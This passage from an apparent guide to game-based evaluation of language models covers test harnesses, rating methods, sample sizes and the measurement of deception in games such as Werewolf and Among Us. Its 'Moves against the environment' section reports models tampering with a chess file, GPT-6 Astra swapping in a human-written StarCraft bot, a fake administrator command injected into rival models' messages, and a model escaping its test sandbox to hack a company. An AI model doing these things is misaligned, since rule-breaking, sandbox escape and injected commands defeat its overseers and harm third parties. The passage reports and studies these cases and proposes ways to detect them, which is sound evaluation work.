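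Neither harness lets the fastest model speak first. Clocktower Radio rejected real-time conversation because a model's speed depends partly on its provider's servers, and because models that reason at length would always answer late. Time limits can cause the same problem. Duffy and colleagues allow 30 seconds for a response, which could penalize a slow reasoning model when its provider's servers are busy.

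A builder can also run the game without messages to measure how much communication affects the results. The two strongest models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, scored almost the same when players could negotiate. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendly relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. In Imran's Coup games, players were 7.4% more likely to get away with a bluff when there was no discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to do better than GPT-5 mini only in those silent games. That reversal could easily be luck, since there were only 53 games across six models and two conditions, but it illustrates why a ranking from silent games may not apply to games with discussion.

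### Invalid moves

Duffy and colleagues' harness treats late or badly formatted answers like illegal orders. It allows a retry, and if that fails, the unit holds. In a negotiation, a player whose retry fails sends no message. Across the models in the benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders.

These failures can also make a model's behavior easy to misread, in addition to affecting its score. A unit that holds because its order was illegal looks the same as one ordered to hold out of caution, and a player whose message failed to arrive in time looks evasive. In a study of promises, an illegal support order could be mistaken for a betrayal. The harness should therefore record the model's original answer, the number of retries and the move finally entered, and mark every move that the harness supplied itself.

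Errors should also be reported per order, for positions with similar numbers of units, to avoid penalizing a model for doing well. For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn rose with the number of units they controlled. Only o3 and its larger version, o3-pro, showed almost no increase. A model with a constant error rate would also make more errors per turn as it conquered more of the board, because it would write more orders.

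A legal order can still be useless. About half of the models' support orders failed, some because an enemy attacked the supporting unit and others because the order had no effect, such as when a unit supported a move that nobody made. The first kind of failure is normal in play, but an unmatched support order may indicate a misunderstanding between allies or an error by the model.

### The prompt experiment

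Early in the project, Duffy and colleagues noticed that their models played very passively. Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, told its units to hold in 58.9% of its orders. Holding units capture nothing, so this is a poor way to reach 18 supply centers. The researchers rewrote the prompts three times, each time urging the model more strongly to attack.

| Prompt | Main change | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
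|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| First rewrite | Ranks the possible actions, with support for the player's own attacks before support for allies | 45.8% |
| Second rewrite | Calls nearly every hold a wasted turn and explains that failed attacks still tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Third rewrite | Equates holding with losing, makes the model state how many centers it will capture, and adds examples of support orders | 24.1% |

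With the third rewrite, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves, and its support orders succeeded 18% more often. The success rate of move orders rose with each rewrite for every model tested, so the models were attacking more competently as well as more often. Devstral-Small, playing France, captured nearly twice as many supply centers as before and won nine games out of ten, up from three. Ten games is a small sample, but a gap this large would appear only about one time in fifty if the prompt made no difference.

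The third rewrite changed the tone, the required answer and the examples together, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes affected the results. A second experiment tested such changes separately. Duffy and colleagues saved a single position and had Devstral-Small play all seven powers from it many times, with a different prompt in each condition. This method, which they call critical state analysis, uses about one eightieth of the text that whole games would need, and 120 repetitions cost less than $10.

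Three changes helped: repeating the legal moves in a short list, leaving out the order history, and explaining support orders with 12 examples. Combining all three worked best. The explanation of support orders mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support orders themselves. Replaying one position is a quick way to test whether a model understands its instructions. It cannot show whether a prompt helps a model win games, because a bold order that succeeds this turn may leave a home center undefended two turns later.

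### A score belongs to the model and the harness together

To avoid pushing models toward a particular style, Duffy and colleagues returned to the simpler baseline prompts for their benchmark. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, up to the game year 1925. Its score is the number of years it survived plus its supply centers at the end, with a bonus for each year remaining if it won early. For example, a model that reaches 1925 with six centers scores 25 + 6 = 31.

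Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has almost ten times as many parameters, averaged 35.4. If a better prompt doubled a six-center result to twelve, the score would rise from 31 to 37. That six-point gain would be larger than the 4.3-point gap between the two models. A better prompt might help both models equally and leave their order unchanged, but a builder cannot assume this, because smaller models were particularly responsive to the rewrites.

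Even the baseline prompts encourage aggressive play in Diplomacy. The standard instructions for each power include "Expand aggressively" and advise against passive holds. A model's aggression, or its broken promises, which Duffy and colleagues also tracked, may therefore partly reflect these instructions.

Clocktower Radio reports a similar effect of instructions. Its harness requires every model to show that it has considered several possible explanations of the evidence, such as one in which a player is lying and another in which that player is poisoned. This requirement significantly improved the performance of all models, even those that already reason privately before they answer. It makes sense when testing how well models can play, but not when testing whether they would consider several explanations without being told to.

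A game test result describes one version of a model playing with particular prompts, memory, retries and opponents. Publishing the test harness lets others reproduce the result. Running the main comparison with two quite different prompts is better still, because a ranking that holds under both is more likely to reflect the models. Prompts that mention lying may also affect a model's honesty, so a builder should at least save their exact wording. Imran's Coup prompt, for example, includes a note that players can bluff about their characters.

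### Moves against the environment

A capable agent can attack the harness as well as misunderstand it. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models to win against a strong chess engine and let them enter commands on the computer that ran the game. Some models tampered with the game, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position so that the engine had a losing position. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did this without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

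Giving a model the tools it needs for longer tasks can also let it substitute someone else's work for its own, which a model that can only name a legal chess move cannot do. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes an example from StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write programs that play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Each model has an hour to write a C++ bot that plays the Protoss, one of the game's three species. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto, and was doing badly. It downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and used it in place of its own.

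The story spread in the words of Rod Breslau, who was watching the contest and posted the same day that Astra had become frustrated and cheated. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, wrote more soberly that he was rolling back Astra's code to keep it from being contaminated and would let it continue. Kotzer's article for Kotaku on October 3 quotes both posts, and Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, retold Kotaku's account a day later. Several headlines therefore rest on one event and a few short posts. The posts are good evidence that Astra swapped the bots, since the organizer had to undo the swap, but nobody measured whether Astra was frustrated.

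Whether importing a bot was cheating depends on the instructions. Kicevski says the task was to build a bot rather than import one, but neither article quotes what Astra was told. Human programmers often reuse public code, and an agent told only to enter the strongest bot might reasonably do the same. If the instructions prohibited importing a bot, the swap would be much clearer evidence that Astra was willing to break rules.

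Astra's later results are just as hard to interpret. Kotzer reports that a few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Two days later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), he asked whether it could "avoid going 0 — 1000" and answered that it could not. Measuring Astra's skill from these two statements would require knowing the opponents and the code version for each game.

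Even in a harness without a command line, a player can exploit rivals that are language models through the messages it sends them. In one of their experiments, Duffy and colleagues told a player about a supposed secret command, worded as an administrator's order, that would make its rivals obey. Mistral-Small played all six rivals, and 31% of these attempts got a rival to stop treating the sender as an enemy. Because the researchers suggested the trick, the result shows how vulnerable the recipients were but doesn't measure how often models would try it unprompted. The message would not have fooled a human player. To separate such wins from ordinary persuasion, a harness can label every message as coming from another player, and the evaluator can search the messages for text that imitates instructions.

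Tampering is easiest to notice when the agent cannot edit the record of the game. The builder can keep the official position on a separate machine, accept moves only through a narrow interface, and replay the recorded moves from the start after each game. If the replay ends in a different position, something other than a legal move changed the board. This check would catch an edited chess file, but not a swapped StarCraft bot, which plays by the rules. To detect a swapped bot, the builder needs a log of downloads and file changes, a comparison of the submitted code with well-known public bots, and an alert for sudden jumps in strength.

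Closing off the test environment helps, but a model may still escape. Kicevski mentions a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which an experimental OpenAI model exploited a vulnerability to escape its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a solution. Contests for human-written StarCraft bots already bar the bots from reading or writing files outside their own directories, and a test of language model agents should both state and enforce such a limit.

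The builder should also decide before the first game how to score an attempt to alter the code. Rolling back the code, as McPheeters did, lets a contest continue. In a benchmark, however, the attempt is itself a result, so the evaluator should save the altered files, exclude the game from the win rate and report how often attempts occurred.

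## Rating players and comparing them with people

A model that wins 60% of its games may be a strong player, or it may have met weak opponents or played the easier side more often. Rating methods correct for the strength of opponents by estimating every player's strength from who beat whom. Correcting for sides, seats and luck depends on how the organizers arrange the games.

### Elo ratings in Among Us

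The best-known method is the Elo rating, which the physics professor Arpad Elo devised for chess. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, the share of games a player should win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal ratings give 1/2, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far a single game can move the rating. An upset therefore changes a rating much more than an expected result does.

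Chess has one player on each side, but Among Us has teams, so in *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adapt the formula by comparing each impostor's rating with the average rating of the crewmates it faced. Suppose an impostor rated 1500 plays against a crew that averages 1600. D is 100, and 10<sup>0.25</sup> is about 1.78, so the impostor's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.78), or about 36%. With K at 32, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, if the impostors win, and loses 32 × 0.36, or about 12 points, if they lose.

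Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 seven-player games, each with two impostors, and assigned players at random from 18 models popular in April 2025. They gave each model a "deception Elo" for its games as an impostor and a "detection Elo" for its games as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, but smaller models and models without reasoning training were about as good at detection. The researchers concluded that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

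The rating method could produce part of this pattern. Both impostors get credit for a win, even if one talked the crew out of a correct vote and the other said nothing. Random partners even this out over many games, but they also dilute each model's influence, more so in a larger team. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and a model is 100 points better than the typical model at both deceiving and detecting. Its deception rating would settle about 50 points above average but its detection rating only about 20, because it makes up half of a pair of impostors and a fifth of a crew of five.

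In a separate set of 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters won more often as an impostor, and the much smaller Phi-4 won more often as a crewmate. Dilution would not reverse the order of the two models, so the difference between deceiving and detecting may be real, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

An impostor can also win without deceiving anyone. In this version of the game, the impostors win if 50 steps pass before the crew finishes its tasks, so a slow crew raises the impostors' deception ratings. Mirakhor used more than 8,700 games to examine whether impostors win by deceiving or by other means.

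### Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill

Elo designed his method for people, whose skill changes over time, so recent games count most. As a result, a rating never settles. With K at 32 and evenly matched opponents, luck alone typically keeps a rating about 50 points above or below the player's true level, however many games the player completes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between games unless it keeps notes, so there is usually no reason to give its latest games more weight.

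The Bradley-Terry method uses the same formula for predictions but considers all the results together. It finds the ratings that make those results most likely, so the order of the games doesn't matter. If there are only two models and one wins three games out of four, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(3), or about 191 points, because a lead of that size predicts a 75% win rate.

With more players, a single set of ratings has to fit every pairing, which is sometimes impossible. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all at the same rate, the three receive equal ratings, which don't show that each usually beats one of the others. The results of the program that defeated KataGo but lost to amateur Go players, for example, don't fit on one scale.

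TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for the Xbox Live gaming service, records an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, as TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* explains. The uncertainty starts high for new players and falls as they play. A surprising result changes the skill estimate more than an expected one. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players, so the organizers of the MindGames competition used it to rate agents that had played different numbers of games. In their system, every agent starts with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3.

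No rating method can repair results distorted by invalid moves, as in the competition's Secret Mafia games. *MINDGAMES* reports that the best small-model entry made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended play in 61 games. Among top entries, games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game lasts 8 to 12. The organizers suggest that if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical broken-off game ends before half the normal length, the ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

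### How many games a ranking needs

The Elo formula can also be used to calculate how many games it takes to tell two players apart. The last column of the table gives the number of head-to-head games needed for an 80% chance of a result so lopsided that two equal players would produce it less than 5% of the time. These figures are for games with no draws and no advantage for either side.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected win rate | Games needed |
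|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76% | about 27 |
| 400 | 91% | about 10 |

Many published rankings are based on fewer games than this. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models played Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair. Ten matches can reveal little besides a very large gap between two models. Combining all the pairings helps, since each model played 60 matches in total, but Foaster also calculates a separate rating for each role, and each of those ratings is based on fewer games.

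Clocktower Radio publishes a margin of error with each Bradley-Terry rating, so readers can check which differences are reliable. In an undated snapshot with 25 entries, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is first with 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and Claude Opus 4.6 is eighth with 1636 ± 77 after 31. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on this 111-point gap is √(105² + 77²), or about 130 points, so the two models could be equally good. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many matches.

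The MindGames organizers required at least 50 games for each final entry in Secret Mafia. Even after about 130 games each, the two best small-model entries had ratings of 27.2 ± 2.8 and 23.8 ± 2.8, which is weak evidence that the first was better.

### Sides, seats and names

Playing more games does not make a comparison fair if one player keeps getting an advantage. In Clocktower Radio's snapshot, the good team won 790 of 1,322 games, or 60%, so a model that played on the good side more often would appear stronger than it was. Each match therefore consists of two mirrored games, in which the models swap sides.

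The site also reports win rates for each side separately, and these can differ widely between models with similar ratings. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as the good team and 74% as the evil team. MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%, respectively, though its rating was only four points lower. The separate rates would be useful to someone choosing a model to test lie detection.

The size of the advantage depends on the rules. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of eight-player Werewolf by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play every seat in 500 games of each. Under standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of the time because the seer could announce its role at once and the doctor could then protect it every night. The villagers' win rate fell to 56.7% when the researchers barred the doctor from protecting itself or from protecting the same player two nights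 in a row, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first.

Rotating the speaking order matters because speaking last is an advantage. In a simplified version of Mafia played by language models, detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. In an otherwise even game, that is equivalent to about 50 Elo points, as large as some of the differences that rankings are meant to measure. Players' names had a smaller effect in the same game: players called Bob did 2.2 percentage points better than players called Diana.

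The order of voting can matter too. When players vote one after another, a werewolf who votes late can see whether its partner is in danger and decide whether to save it or join the majority. A builder can cancel such effects by rotating or shuffling the names, seats and voting order. The record of each game should include all three, so an evaluator can check whether the shuffling worked.

### Werewolf and poker in Kaggle Game Arena

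Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, run Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete. It started with chess in 2025. On February 2, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the platform was adding Werewolf and poker. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were leading in Werewolf at the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the full results in September, but these cover only the models from February and leave out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models released later in the year.

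| Model | Werewolf, equilibrium rating | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 46.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −19.2 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −94.9 |

The equilibrium rating treats the choice of a model as a move in a larger game. Roughly, a different person chooses the model for each role in Werewolf and wants that role's side to win. In the Nash equilibrium, each person may pick at random from a mix of several models. A model's rating is how much better or worse it would do than this mix if everyone else kept to theirs. The best models therefore score about zero, and the others score below zero.

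One advantage of this rating over a simple average is that it can be divided into contributions from each role, which shows where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, had negative contributions as the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing true information without arousing suspicion. GPT-5 mini had negative contributions in every role.

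The other advantage is that a model gains little from beating opponents that nobody would choose, whereas an average counts those wins in full. In poker, for example, Grok 4 came third by total winnings despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and made much of its profit from a few weak opponents, so its position depends heavily on which other models take part. In Werewolf, a team Elo rating and OpenSkill, a method similar to TrueSkill, put the models in much the same order but separated the best ones less clearly across the 31,472 games.

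Poker requires far more play because the cards add so much luck. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. As in Libratus's match, the organizers repeated the same cards with the sides reversed, here in sequences of 100 hands. Each model played about 180,000 hands, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's winnings was still 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin of ±7. An earlier online contest, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so with that few hands GPT-5.2's margin would have been about ±48, as large as its average winnings.

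After every hand, the harness showed both players each other's cards, even if one had folded, and the models could reread all earlier hands in the sequence. This helped opponents learn how often a model bluffed, whereas in ordinary poker a player whose bluff succeeds can keep the cards hidden. The models were also prompted to begin with game-theoretic play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

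The models' poker styles differed widely, but aggression alone did not explain which models won. Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded its big blind 44% of the time when the opponent raised, and lost money overall. GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time in the same situation and won the most. But GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it opened the betting, and lost twice as much as GPT-5.2 won. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model in Werewolf and the third worst of ten in poker, so a high rating in one game of hidden information does not reliably predict a high rating in another.

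### Blood on the Clocktower

Clocktower Bench, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 5, 2026, tests more recent models. Patel spent about $20,000 building the harness and running 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower (Patel, 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*). Copies of one model made up the whole good team, and copies of another made up the whole evil team. This avoids the problem of shared credit in Among Us, because each side's result belongs to one model. But, like Ataraxos's scores in Hanabi, the results show only how well a model cooperates with copies of itself.

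GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Elo formula converts that lead into a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−1.075</sup>), or about 92%.

In one game that Patel describes, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The leader of the evil team is the Demon, who kills a player each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. One of its teammates, the Baron, had a power that would keep helping the evil team after he died, so he privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the village executed the Baron. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the true role of anyone the village executes, then announced that the Baron had been evil. This convinced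 the good team that the Demon really was the Investigator, and they trusted it until the evil team won.

The plan required the two players to cooperate in secret and to predict how the good team would interpret a true piece of evidence. The Demon correctly accused the Baron but lied about how it knew.

Patel chose this one game because it was impressive. It shows that Astra can carry out such a plan, but not how often it does so or how often similar plans fail. An evaluator could find out by counting every game in which an evil player accuses a teammate, then comparing the results of those games with the results of the others.

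The rankings also warrant some caution. The 92% is a prediction from two ratings, and confirming it would require the results of games between those two models, reported separately for each side. If ten models had shared the 386 games equally, each pair would have played fewer than nine, which is enough to notice a gap of 430 points but not to order models of similar strength. Patel's ratings also cannot be compared with Clocktower Radio's, even though both include Claude Opus 4.6, because rating differences are meaningful only within one set of games and the two harnesses differ.

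### Mafia transcripts from models and people

All these ratings compare models with each other. The most direct way to compare a model with people is to put each in the same seat against the same opponents. Xu and colleagues did this with their Werewolf agent, which won as often as a human in its place, and Meta entered Cicero anonymously in a league of human Diplomacy players. Other researchers have compared games played by models with separate games played by people, which is easier to arrange but leaves more differences between the games to account for.

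Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafiosi and eight ordinary players. The players could send messages at any time, as in an online chat. The researchers compared these games with 28 games between people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed and guessed who the two mafiosi were. The table shows how often it identified at least one of them.

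| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

Random guesses would be right in about 38% of the model games and 40% of the human games. Averaged over all transcripts, the detector scored 52% on the models and 59% on people, so Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived more effectively.

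The evidence for this is weak. The two averages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts, many of them from the same games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Kao and colleagues write that the result holds regardless of the day, but on day 4 the detector did better against the models. That reversal comes from only 17 games, so it may also be due to chance.

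The comparison uses the same detector and most of the same rules, but the conversations differed greatly in length. People wrote about 73 messages per game, averaging six words each, while the models wrote about 269, averaging 110 words. A model game therefore contained roughly 29,500 words, compared with 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that this did not overwhelm the detector, because it improved as it read more days. But a single day of a model game was already about 20 times as long as a complete human game, and later days also reveal more votes and deaths, which would help even a detector that struggled with the length.

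The models also had an advantage unrelated to their skill at lying. All ten players were copies of GPT-4o, so the mafiosi and the innocent players wrote in the same style. People's writing styles differ, which gives a detector more clues but may also mislead it. Researchers could test the effect of style by limiting models to six-word messages or by using different models as the innocent players.

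### Secret Hitler and human experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about models as deceivers. He tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 in Secret Hitler and compared their play with about 1,000 games by experienced players on secrethitler.io. Bauer and several colleagues later built on this study with ParliamentBench, a separate benchmark.

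In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority plays against a secret fascist minority. One of the fascists is Hitler, who wins the game for that side if elected chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted. Llama 3.3 70B won 33.3% of its games as an ordinary fascist, compared with 57.7% for human players, and 84.6% as Hitler, compared with 54.5% for humans. Bauer's explanation is that Hitler does best by behaving like an agreeable liberal, which comes easily to a model trained to be helpful, whereas an ordinary fascist has to actively mislead the others.

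The models and the people earned these win rates under different conditions. Each model played in a five-player game against four simple programs that used reputation scores for every player to decide whom to trust. The people mostly played seven-player games against other experts. In seven-player games, Hitler does not know who the other fascists are, which makes the role harder.

The low win rate for fascists also depends on the prompt. In Bauer's main tests, models reasoned in writing before each action and kept notes between rounds. When he removed both, Llama's win rate as a fascist was 55.2%, close to the human figure. Restoring only the written reasoning lowered it by 23 percentage points, so the instruction to reason may account for most of the apparent gap between Llama and people in this role.

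Bauer also found that games with models were shorter, lasting about 8 rounds compared with 12.9 for people. Bauer attributes this to the models' willingness to cooperate, but four of the five players in each game were simple programs, so the length mostly reflects how those programs voted. Most models approved proposed governments more often than people did, but their voting varied widely. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters voted yes 95% of the time and the version with 27 billion parameters 55%, compared with 53% for people. Despite these differences, average game length only ranged from 7.6 to 8.4 rounds across models.

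Bauer compared models' decisions with those of human experts in the same position by having three models replay a decisive round near the end of human games. Bauer measured how often a model's vote on a government matched the expert's, counting only cases in which the model and the expert had nominated a chancellor from the same side. Llama 3.3 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 54% for a random player and 87% for a program that followed a popular strategy guide. Similar tests exist for Werewolf. *MINDGAMES* describes models' agreement with human strategy in social deduction games as generally weak.

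Replaying a position removes the differences in opponents and number of players, but it measures agreement with experts, which can differ from good play. Almost every ending requires the players to approve a government first, so most of the experts' votes in a final round were probably yes. The strategy-guide program always votes yes as a liberal, so it could have matched many of those votes without understanding the position. About half the human games ended when Hitler was elected chancellor. A liberal who voted yes in the final round of one of those games helped lose it, so a model that voted no there would have received a lower score for a better vote.

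## Measuring deception in hidden-role games

An impostor's win rate is a poor measure of deception, because an impostor can also win by killing quickly, hiding until time runs out, or facing a crew that votes badly. Mirakhor gives the example of two impostors with similar ratings. One talks three crewmates into skipping every vote, while the other kills twice in the first three turns and never speaks again. To measure deception, researchers have to look at what the impostors said and did, and whether anyone believed them.

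### Asking players whether they lied

The most direct method is to ask the speaker. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has language models play 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or made something up. The other players privately say whether they think the statement was deceptive and rate how suspicious it was from 0 to 1. Each listener also keeps a running score for every speaker, updated by adding 70% of the newest rating to 30% of the old score. If a listener's score for Emma was 0.4 and the listener rates her latest statement 0.9, the new score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

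These reports give separate scores for lying and for detecting lies. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed about 72% of the time. But speakers described 69% of all statements as deceptive, so random accusations would have been right 69% of the time. Detection was also weak on a second measure. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, listeners were more suspicious of the deceptive one only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

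The published figures conflict, so it is unclear how often the werewolves lied. According to the abstract, they deceived in 31% of turns, and the games produced 7,320 statements. The results table covers only 324 statements, and in it werewolves reported deception in 56 of 74, or 76%. Villagers, who have much less to hide, reported it in 107 of 150, or 71%. Self-reports are a poor basis for scoring lies because, apparently, either the models count ordinary caution as deception or the question encourages them to say yes.

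### Checking claims against the game log

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares players' statements with the game log. The game resembles Among Us, with five crewmates and one impostor, and players see pictures of their surroundings as well as text. GPT-5.5 splits each statement from a meeting into separate claims. If Blue says, "I was in Storage, and I saw Red in Reactor," GPT-5.5 extracts one claim about Blue's location and one about a sighting. Ordinary code then looks up where both players were. The first claim is true if the log shows Blue in Storage at the time, and the second is false if Blue was never in a position to see Red in Reactor.

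GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games. Of the crewmates' checkable claims about locations and sightings, 15.1% were false, and 11.5% of their accusations had no support. These figures are averages over all three models, although the paper's abstract attributes them to the strongest agent. GPT-5.5 won most often on the majority side (81% of its games), with 16.4% of its claims false and 12.1% of its accusations unsupported. Claude Opus 4.7 had lower rates of false claims (11.5%) and unsupported accusations (9.6%) but won only 74% of its majority-side games.

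The test for accusations is lenient. It counts an accusation as supported if the accuser saw something relevant or if another player had already named the same suspect in that meeting. A single baseless accusation can therefore make every later one against that suspect look supported. Accusations that repeated another player's in this way made up 43.4% of the total.

Impostors made false claims only somewhat more often than crewmates. About 22.1% of impostors' checkable claims were false, compared with 15.1% of crewmates', although the impostor figure also includes claims about tasks. If all six players made the same number of claims, the five crewmates would make 5 × 15.1 = 75.5 false claims for every 22.1 from the impostor, which is more than three quarters of the total. A crew that ejected anyone caught in a false statement would therefore usually eject a crewmate.

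A log check also misses palters, which are true but misleading statements, such as an impostor's accurate claim to have been in Medbay when the report came in. Yuan and colleagues call the impostors' deception crude because only 1.3% of their false claims were nearly true, such as claiming to have been somewhere "the whole time" after a brief visit. But this measure covers only false claims, so it would miss an impostor that misled the crew using only true statements.

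### Telling lies from mistakes

Yuan and colleagues count a false claim as a hallucination if a crewmate makes it and as deception if an impostor does. This is a reasonable default, since crewmates seldom gain by lying, but it can misclassify claims from either side. The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained sometimes made up evidence against the real impostor. Impostors can also forget where they were. If they make mistakes as often as crewmates do, about 15 of every 100 impostor claims would be false by accident, and only about seven would be deliberate lies.

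An evaluator can classify a statement by checking what information the speaker had. Suppose an impostor says it was in Medbay when it was in Electrical. If its prompt listed Electrical as its location, it had the correct information and probably lied. If an earlier summary had already replaced Electrical with Medbay, it was repeating an error. Private notes can also show why a speaker said something. Agarwal and colleagues ask speakers to explain each label, and a speaker who left something out to protect its role gives a different explanation from one who was unsure of the facts. These explanations can be wrong, so the evaluator should compare them with what the harness showed the player. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, may provide another check.

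A better harness can also prevent many mistakes. In Mirakhor's version of Among Us, players with free-form notes often referred to rooms they had never visited, and the hallucination rate in meetings was 64.5%. The rate fell to 7.8% when players instead recorded their movements and observations in a short form and a filter rejected impossible claims. When players make fewer honest errors, a false statement is better evidence of a lie.

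### Vague answers and other verbal signs

Some researchers study how impostors speak rather than whether each statement is true. Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini to sort statements from their 1,100 games into types of deception. Equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) made up 91.2% of the statements Gemini classified as deceptive, falsification (stating something false) 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. The rest were incomplete or impossible to classify. None of the types helped the impostors win.

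The published list of categories doesn't include honest statements, which makes the 91.2% hard to interpret. One of its examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A crewmate who walked past Storage and saw nothing could honestly say the same. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections and suggest that impostors become evasive under pressure, but those games also have more meetings and therefore more statements of every kind. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, so the results may not apply to other models. The study shows that outright false statements were rare in these games, so counting only lies would have missed most of what might have been deceptive.

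Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, tested verbal signs of deception more carefully, using 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. They tried to separate the language of deception from the language of a role. A seer, for example, talks about inspections whether or not anyone is lying. A simple text classifier distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but it also distinguished innocent players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. The main comparison therefore includes only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, and adjusts for the speaking model and statement length.

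Several differences remained after these controls. Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty, slightly more expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. These differences were far too small to identify a wolf from one speech. The gap in certainty words was 0.074 per 100 words, or about one extra word in 1,350.

The most noticeable sign of a wolf, a seemingly greater use of emotional language, came almost entirely from the word *tai*, Chinese for "too". Players used it in phrases like "too much of a coincidence", which judge another player's story and reveal little about the speaker's emotions. Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 words per 100.

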